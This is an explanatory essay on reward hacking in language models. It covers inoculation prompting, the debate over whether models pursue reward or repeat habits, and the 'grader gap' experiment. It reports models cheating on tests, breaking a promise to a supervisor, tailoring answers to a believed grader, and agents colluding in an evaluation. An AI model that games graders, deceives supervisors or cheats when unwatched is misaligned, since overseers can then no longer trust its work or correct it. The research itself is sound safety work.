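Inoculation prompting can limit the spread from reward hacking to other misaligned behaviour. Developers change the training prompts to request the unwanted behaviour, then remove the request when people use the model. According to *Inoculation Adapters* (2026), this reduced the emergent misalignment from reward hacking in production training by 75–90%. The exploit is the same, but using it no longer goes against the instructions, so the model is less likely to learn that it is the sort of system that ignores them.

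In *Inoculation Prompting*, Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025) tested a related use with SFT. For coding examples, they used prompts requesting programs that pass the supplied tests but fail on other inputs. Models trained this way were less likely to cheat when the request was removed, and they kept most of the useful skills in the examples. The method worked better with prompts that strongly elicited the unwanted behaviour before training.

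The imitation loss may explain why. When a model gives an example a probability p, training pushes that example's score up with a strength of 1 − p. If the model gives the cheating program a probability of 0.01 after an ordinary prompt, the push is 0.99. If a prompt that requests cheating raises the probability to 0.9, the push is only 0.1, so training on the example has less effect on the model's behaviour elsewhere. This calculation is simplified, because it treats each program as a single choice, but it agrees with what Wichers and colleagues observed.

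The protection is incomplete. *Don't Inoculate Everything* (2026) finds that the unwanted behaviour can still appear under unrelated prompts, and that inoculation can interfere with learning the wanted behaviour. As a remedy, it adds a small set of examples that show the wanted behaviour without the unwanted one in different contexts.

Where the permission appears also seems to matter. *Shallow Beliefs* trained models on about 56,000 invented documents that presented reward hacking as compatible with good behaviour. This did not prevent emergent misalignment when the models later learned to hack. A general statement learned from documents may be too weakly connected to a particular task to change what the model learns from that task.

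### Pursuing reward or repeating what worked

Alex Turner's essay *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022) argues that we shouldn't assume a model that cheats is pursuing reward, since it may only have acquired habits that reward happened to select. In an update such as REINFORCE, the reward is a number that multiplies a gradient. The update strengthens whatever computation produced the rewarded action, and that computation need not represent reward at all. The agent that ran to the right is a simple example.

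The argument for the other reading is that modern training is varied, and a trick like skipping difficult tests works only where the checker allows it. A model that worked out how each task would be graded, and did whatever would pass, could earn reward on tasks with many different flaws. Training might therefore select this general strategy over a collection of separate tricks.

These positions are closer than they appear, because a tendency to find out what the grader rewards could itself be a habit that reward selected. Turner's point about the update would still hold. The remaining dispute is over how general the learned habits are and whether they depend on the model's beliefs about grading.

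Højmark and colleagues, from OpenAI and Apollo Research, devised an experiment to test that dependence. They trained two copies of a model on invented documents with opposite claims. For one copy, the documents said that the grader preferred a certain way of writing loops in code and that OpenAI's leadership preferred the alternative. For the other copy, the preferences were reversed. Their measure is

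grader gap = rate of the feature when the grader prefers it − rate of the feature when the grader opposes it

If a model used the feature 80% of the time in the first case and 30% in the second, the gap would be 50 points. Setting the grader against another authority matters because a model might also use the feature more if it had only read about it more often or assumed that everyone wanted it. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026) explains that the researchers changed the models' beliefs by training, rather than stating them in the prompt, because a model that reads such claims in its prompt may suspect that it is being tested.

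The grader gap tended to grow across successive copies of o3 saved during its reward training, before any safety training. The gaps between other pairs of authorities stayed small. The late copy's honesty also depended much more on what it believed the grader rewarded. In one test, it had to promise a supervisor not to use a forbidden tool and could finish the task only by breaking that promise.

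In an even clearer example, someone asked a copy of the model saved late in training for a random odd number. The prompt also contained a stray block of data indicating that a grader would reward even numbers, and the model answered 4.

This is good evidence that reward training can make a model's behaviour depend on its beliefs about the grader. The method also gave sensible results on models with known tendencies. Training GPT-OSS 120B to reward hack raised its average gap from 33 points to 86. But a version of Kimi K2.5 that had learned reward hacking less thoroughly changed far less. The evidence of growth during ordinary training comes only from o3, and the measure can't distinguish a model that values approval for its own sake from one that seeks it for another purpose.

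Other observations fit narrower habits. Højmark and colleagues acknowledge that a model can learn to mark difficult tests as "skip" without reasoning about rewards. When the Olmo model reasoned towards an honest solution and then cheated, its behaviour looked more like such a habit than a deliberate attempt to please a grader. UK AISI likewise found that models often cheated without discussing it in their reasoning. But missing reasoning is weak evidence, because models can leave out what influenced them.

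The Hugging Face incident supports a mixture. Its agents thought at length about the scorer, even though an evaluation, unlike training, gives no reward that could change the model. Yet some of them risked failing their own tasks to gather information for the others, which is odd for an agent pursuing only its own score. Some of these agents believed they had already spoiled their chances and so had little to lose, but Wijk and colleagues also report a general inclination to help other agents. OpenAI thinks the improvised cooperation grew out of training with an official tool for working together, which would make it a habit carried into a setting where nobody had intended it.

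The distinction affects what developers can expect from penalising the cheating they find. A penalty should make a trick less common if the model has learned that particular trick. But a model that has learned to follow the grader may learn only that this grader now punishes the trick, and it could return to cheating when its input suggests that nobody is checking.
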